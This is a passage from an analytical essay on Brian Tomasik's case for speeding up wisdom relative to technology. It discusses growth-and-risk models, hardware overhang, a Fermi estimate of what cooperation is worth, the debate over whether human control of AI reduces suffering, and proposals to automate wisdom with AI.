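The case for faster growth is clearer for threats that arrive regardless of progress. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that an asteroid, a supervolcano or an alien civilisation could arrive before humanity is ready. Even a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over 1,000 years. Christiano replied that if progress eventually makes people safe, getting there a year earlier avoids only one year of risk, or 0.01%. He thought the real figure was lower still, and that work aimed directly at such disasters would do more good for the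 money.

A later estimate strengthens his reply. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites research that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1% over 1,000 years.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

A stagnant world would also have to live indefinitely with man-made dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. In the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) argued that risk rises and then falls as societies get richer. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to want to spend much on safety. On this view, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of surviving in the long run.

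Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simple case in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. A world that passes through a dangerous period twice as fast is exposed to its risk for half as long. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk while the economy doubles is about 3.4% if the doubling takes 35 years and about 1.8% if it takes 17.7 years. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe comes eventually whether growth is fast or slow.

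In their fuller model, society can give up consumption for safety. The yearly risk is c × A^α × x^β, where c, α and β are constants, A is the level of technology, and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. The risk rises with technology and falls as people give up more consumption. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that spent all its extra income on safety would become safer.

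In this model, people at first value extra consumption too much to give any up for safety, and risk rises with technology. As they get richer, another dollar matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of another dollar. In the main simulation, which assumes 2% growth and a current risk of 0.1% a year, that chance is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

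According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version tied risk to consumption, when new technology is the likelier cause. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology directly. Shulman's objection is harder to answer. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader quoted Shulman's complaint that the model treats safety policy as a single decision that the whole world makes in its common interest. Shulman argued that nobody would have built nuclear arsenals if that were so. Real governments bear only part of the harm from a global disaster, and fear of being conquered can make them spend on dangerous technology however rich they are.

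Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their result. They also give an example in which, as in Tomasik's medieval story, safety improves with time however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2, which gives a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Both Tomasik's argument and the choice between this example and the main model depend on how much safety comes with time and how much with wealth.

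The result changes again if the danger comes from inventing something rather than from living with it afterwards. AI probably poses this kind of danger, at least if the first powerful system determines the future. If policy stays the same and each invention carries a fixed risk, the speed of growth makes no difference to the overall risk, much as Christiano thought. If developing several inventions at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster growth is worse.

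AI could also arrive before growth has paid for much safety. In the 2024 simulation, risk doesn't begin to fall for roughly another 25 years. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post similarly wrote in 2020 that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI came within 50 to 100 years. The model also measures success by survival, which suffering reducers who fear space colonisation may not count as a gain.

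The abstract of the updated *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more measured. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they presumably have to choose between wealth and safety.

Even if more time before AI would be valuable, slower growth is a poor way to get it. In Gan's model, an AI lab can postpone capability research while its computing power keeps growing. Computing power quadruples each year in the main scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can follow its original research path with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. Slower growth lacks this advantage because it also delays the resources for safety. The delay also helps little if safety research is unproductive.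 Meeting Gan's limit on monthly risk takes at least 17.2 months of work with all the lab's computers. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the scenario allows.

Tomasik concludes that "the upshot is unclear" for economic growth. Even if growth were good, he doubts that promoting it would usually be the best use of an altruist's money, since strong competitive and political pressures already favour it. He allows for exceptions such as open borders, a growth-promoting policy that faces stronger political opposition. He also points out that people promote growth through particular policies, which favour some activities over others, so a policy's effects on technology and wisdom are likely to be more lopsided than those of growth in general.

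## Which work to speed up, and how effective altruists responded

Tomasik also ranks kinds of work. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he puts social science first because it comes "logically prior to everything else". He doesn't explain the phrase, but presumably he means that the dangers he describes come largely from how people and states treat one another, which social scientists study. He thinks the humanities and the pure natural sciences can also help, but probably less for the same effort.

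Tomasik values pure science partly because the hard sciences teach a clarity of thought that he thinks can dissolve some confusions in philosophy, and because anyone who hopes to steer technology has to understand the technology. But popular science may also draw more people into research and speed up discoveries that society can't yet handle. He guesses that the benefits outweigh the risks for mathematics, physics, ecology and palaeontology. He is less sure about computer science, neuroscience and AI, which have more technological uses.

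Tomasik has mixed views on several things that sound like wisdom. Education in general produces engineers as well as philosophers, so he would specifically expand cross-disciplinary and philosophical teaching. He takes no side on cognitive enhancement, which might help or hurt the chances of controlling AI. Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments and prediction markets to help institutions react sensibly to AI. Tomasik objects that these would indirectly speed up technology, and that militaries might use them in an arms race. He also thinks philosophy is more likely to make people compassionate, so his ranking depends on people's values as well as their knowledge.

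Christiano ranked the social and hard sciences much as Tomasik did, but was less hopeful about what social science achieves. In the comments under *On progress and prosperity* (2014), he guessed that most improvement in institutions comes from people trying to run their own organisations better, with economists and other social scientists "a distant second". If he is right, funding more social science may be a weak way to improve institutions. Tomasik gives no evidence about how often such research changes institutions.

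### Computer hardware

Tomasik names two technologies that are probably bad to accelerate. One is computer hardware, and he takes most of his reasons for this from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Faster computers may bring general AI sooner. They make it cheaper to build, so more groups, including extreme ones, can join the race. They may also favour brute-force methods that are hard to understand and predict. Tomasik questions this last point, because a computer emulation of a human brain would also be a brute-force method and might be easier to control than a more mathematical design.

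Faster hardware can also create a computing overhang, which is more computing power than current AI software can exploit. Suppose somebody discovers how to write a program with human abilities, and running one copy takes a whole data centre. People can add copies only as fast as they build data centres. If computers had become a thousand times more powerful before the discovery, the same data centre could run a thousand copies on the first day, and society would have far less time to react.

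Slowing AI research while chip makers carry on would widen the gap between hardware and software, which is the source of the danger. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists a related objection she had heard to slowing down, that faster work on AI makes progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than the length of the wait. Tomasik can answer that hardware should slow down too, and Grace mentions regulating the production and trade of computing power as one way to do it. But in Gan's model, spare computing power is what allows a lab that has delayed its capability research to do so much safety work.

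### Artificial consciousness and building things early

The other technology is artificial consciousness. Work on it helps AI in general, and Tomasik wants society to become more humane before anyone can manufacture beings that feel. He imagines violent video games marketed for their conscious, lifelike enemies.

Steve Grand, who was trying to build very simple artificial creatures with imaginations, defended his work by arguing that building an imagination is the only way to find out why one is needed. He also hoped the creatures would make people question their assumptions about minds. Tomasik compares this to an argument Bostrom calls "second-guessing": people won't take a risky technology seriously until somebody advances it, so it is better to advance it while it is still weak than to let unused potential build up and arrive all at once.

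Tomasik and Bostrom are both sceptical, because this reasoning can justify any speed. People who want to go slowly can say they are leaving time for reflection, and people who want to go fast can say they are alerting everyone while the risk is small. This is a good reason to distrust the argument when it comes from someone who already wants to build the technology. But it could still be right in a given case, since either effect could be larger. Tomasik's worry about hardware also rests on the danger of a gap that closes suddenly. Slowing hardware would narrow that gap, but so would speeding up software. To choose between them, he needs his separate argument that having more time is better.

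Some evidence favours him. In a 2015 update to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and many others had begun to discuss the risks of AI after Bostrom's book came out, far sooner than he had expected. A book seems to have raised the alarm without anyone building a dangerous machine. Grace points out that hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though she thinks it would be economically valuable and countries never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. Tomasik would rather put effort into the philosophy of consciousness, since existing technical work gives philosophers plenty to discuss.

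### How much the advice can decide

The ranking compares averages over whole fields. Tomasik likens it to the claim that girls are better at language than boys, which he considers true on average even though the two groups overlap a great deal. An average may help a government decide whether to fund more engineering programmes, but it is of little use in judging one engineer's job, so he recommends analysing the specific work when making a career decision.

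Tomasik guessed that direct work on the philosophy of AI, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, does more good per dollar than broad education. He doubted that the difference was vast, because education that made people more thoughtful would also make them better at spotting the most important problems, and AI philosophy is only one of those. The comparison depends partly on how AI arrives. If a few developers could suddenly gain control, it would make sense to concentrate on influencing them. Tomasik expected a gradual change across society, which would give institutions and non-technical thinkers more influence.

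Tomasik mainly wanted to help people judge the side effects of things they were doing anyway. For example, he considers whether to encourage a cousin to study electrical engineering or physics with philosophy. His argument leads him to recommend physics with philosophy "slightly more" than he otherwise would, so a cousin who loves circuits should probably still study engineering.

Tomasik was even less sure about technology in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, an undated page that cites a 2016 paper. He gave a 50% probability that faster technological innovation increases suffering in the far future, and 47% that faster economic growth does. He called most of the numbers quick guesses. A 50% probability is about the weakest view that "may be net negative" could describe.

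### An estimate of what cooperation is worth

Tomasik tried to quantify one part of his programme in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014). It is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies a series of guesses. He follows a single path into the future and sets each guess lower than he thinks likely. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

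| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for a few centuries | 40% |
| Humanity develops strong AI | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build the AI first | 10% |
| Enough work on cooperation would turn the contest into a compromise | 10% |
| Share of that work that one person does in a year | 1 in 10 billion |
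| Reduction in suffering from the compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The rivals' different values would otherwise have had a permanent effect | 10% |
| Discount for work that backfires | 0.3 |

"Enough work" means that one in every hundred working adults spends a career on cooperation, for 200 years. The reduction in suffering is based on a hypothetical contest between two equally strong superpowers. The future contains X suffering if one wins and 1.02X if the other does, for an average of 1.01X. Tomasik supposes that a compromise would give 1.009X. The discount reflects a 65% chance that the work helps and a 35% chance that it does equal harm. Multiplying all the factors gives the result that one year of work prevents 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering.

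He then estimates how much suffering is at stake. Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain 10⁴⁸ years of human experience. Tomasik assumes that one part in 100,000 of it is suffering, that a future this large has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and that people today have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of really being in a position to influence it. Multiplying these figures gives an expected 10²⁵ years of suffering. A year of work would prevent about 60,000 of those years, which at a salary of $150,000 is roughly 150 days of suffering prevented per dollar.

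Tomasik asks readers not to compare this estimate with ordinary cost-effectiveness figures, because his inputs are "so noisy and arbitrary" and most of the value of cooperation probably comes from paths he left out. Changing the 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ would raise the result to 40,000 years of suffering per dollar.

The result isn't really a lower bound, because it could be negative. If the work had a 50% chance of helping instead of 65%, the benefit would be zero, and below 50% the work would do harm. The estimate also treats the size of the future as fixed, although cooperation might make space colonisation more likely by preventing wars. On Tomasik's numbers, a compromise reduces suffering on this path by an average of one part in 10,000, since the 1 in 1,000 reduction has only a 10% chance of mattering. If the compromise also made colonisation one part in 10,000 more likely, the gain would disappear.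 In his table of beliefs, Tomasik gives a 72% probability that human-inspired colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents.

His main argument for cooperation, which doesn't use these numbers, is that much future suffering may come from something nobody can foresee, and that people with peaceful institutions and better values will be better able to deal with it.

### The essay's reception

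Few people have replied to the essay directly. An EA Forum member reposted its summary and table of contents during the forum's Decade Review, but the repost drew no comments. The essay has mostly been used as a reference. Aird discussed it in his guide to the terminology, and the entry on differential progress at Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists it as further reading. The entry describes differential intellectual progress as improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before making further rapid technological progress. That is much closer to Tomasik's version than to Muehlhauser and Salamon's, which was about solving problems in AI safety.

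Grace observed in 2022 that people worried about AI seriously considered differential progress and not speeding AI up, but dismissed or ignored proposals to actively slow it down. She suspected that they would consider slowing AI only under another name. Tomasik's emphasis on speeding up wisdom fits their preference for alternatives to actively slowing AI.

### Would human control of AI reduce suffering?

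The most serious doubt comes from people who share Tomasik's main aim. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding criticises the common assumption that the future will be good if humans keep control of AI and bad if they lose it. He thinks this isn't even roughly true for anyone trying to prevent extreme suffering, because humans have serious moral failings and competition could produce terrible results whether or not humans are in charge. He cites Tomasik's estimate of only a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AI, which matches the figure in Tomasik's own table.

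Pablo Stafforini, who made his own version of the table, is far more pessimistic, giving just 5% to nearly the same claim in *My beliefs, updated*. In *My beliefs*, he explains that uncontrolled AI would probably lead to no suffering at all. He expects a human future to contain more happiness than suffering, so he isn't recommending uncontrolled AI. But a strict suffering reducer who agreed with his 5% would have little reason to help keep AI under human control. Tomasik is less confident that an uncontrolled AI's world would be free of suffering, because the AI might run detailed simulations or use robots that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor (2017) similarly discuss both the extreme suffering that a superintelligence might prevent and the extreme suffering it might cause.

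These doubts weaken the case for direct safety work. Tomasik gives a 53% probability that MIRI reduces suffering in the far future. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the method he used for cooperation would leave 6% of the apparent value of MIRI's work (0.53 − 0.47), compared with 30% for cooperation. MIRI's work would then need about five times as much apparent value per dollar to match cooperation. The numbers are guesses from separate pages, but they seem to conflict with his view that MIRI is the better use of money.

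Vinding's argument is a weaker objection to the broader programme. The 52% figure is about human control versus no human control, whereas Tomasik wants the humans in control to be more cooperative and more concerned about the minds inside their machines. Someone can think human control is about equally likely to be better or worse than none, and still want humane people in control rather than careless ones. Vinding is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial, though he doesn't oppose campaigning for one. But he counts work on values, institutions, diplomatic relations and collective wisdom among the most promising ways to influence a future dominated by AI.

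### Using AI to produce wisdom

Tomasik hoped people would become wiser before powerful AI arrived. A newer proposal is to get some of that wisdom from AI. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt, with the research group AI Impacts, announced $25,000 in prizes in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Tomasik never defined wisdom, but Cotton-Barratt defined it as something like thinking that is "good at avoiding large-scale errors". A plan can be smart without being wise if each step is clever but the steps together no longer serve the original goal.

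Cotton-Barratt asked whether this was just work on AI capabilities, and answered "Maybe!" Wise advice probably requires a very capable system. But he thought two systems with the same general ability could differ in wisdom, and he worried that AI would learn to act cleverly before it learned to act wisely. His view keeps the contrast between wisdom and capability, but only between different abilities of AI. It gives up the extra time Tomasik wanted, because slowing AI would also delay the wise adviser.

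There may not be much extra time anyway. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decision-making struggles to keep up. The paper compares this to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People then couldn't rely on the slow improvement that Tomasik's medieval example depends on, and they might need AI advisers to keep up.

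Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up AI for forecasting, moral reflection, negotiation and checking that countries obey treaties. Developers could do this by collecting specialised training data and designing tests of these skills. Getting these tools even a few months earlier might matter when AI is improving quickly. One group can often build such a tool without anyone else's agreement, while delaying a harmful tool more often requires consensus.

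Tomasik's old objection to forecasting tools applies to many of these systems too, since militaries could use them. Forethought also warns that small cliques could use coordination tools to hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with threats. Such threats should particularly worry suffering reducers, because somebody might carry them out.

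Researchers don't yet agree on what a wise AI would be. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the contest drew 90 entries. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize for arguing that much wisdom comes from applying stored experience instead of working out each problem from scratch. David Manley, a philosopher and judge, objected that following inherited practice is often unwise, and that people might trust an AI's deep-sounding insights without being able to see its reasoning. Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argued that the main obstacle to automating wisdom or philosophy is the lack of precise definitions.

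Mathematics has better definitions and easier tests, and mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* relays Wei Dai's argument that AI is even more skewed than humans towards short tasks with easily verified answers, and that it is worse than humans at philosophy. Tomasik would fear this, although some philosophy can also be checked, such as proofs that certain ethical principles contradict each other.

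But easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. This puzzled METR because in January a team had used a simple model to beat the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried. None of these figures measures philosophy directly, so they don't show how far it lags.

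Philosophers may also be slow to use what AI writes. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and expertise, so they use what they know about an author to decide what to read and how carefully to check it. A mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof from an unknown source, while a philosopher who receives an unfamiliar argument from a machine may need days to judge whether it is any good.
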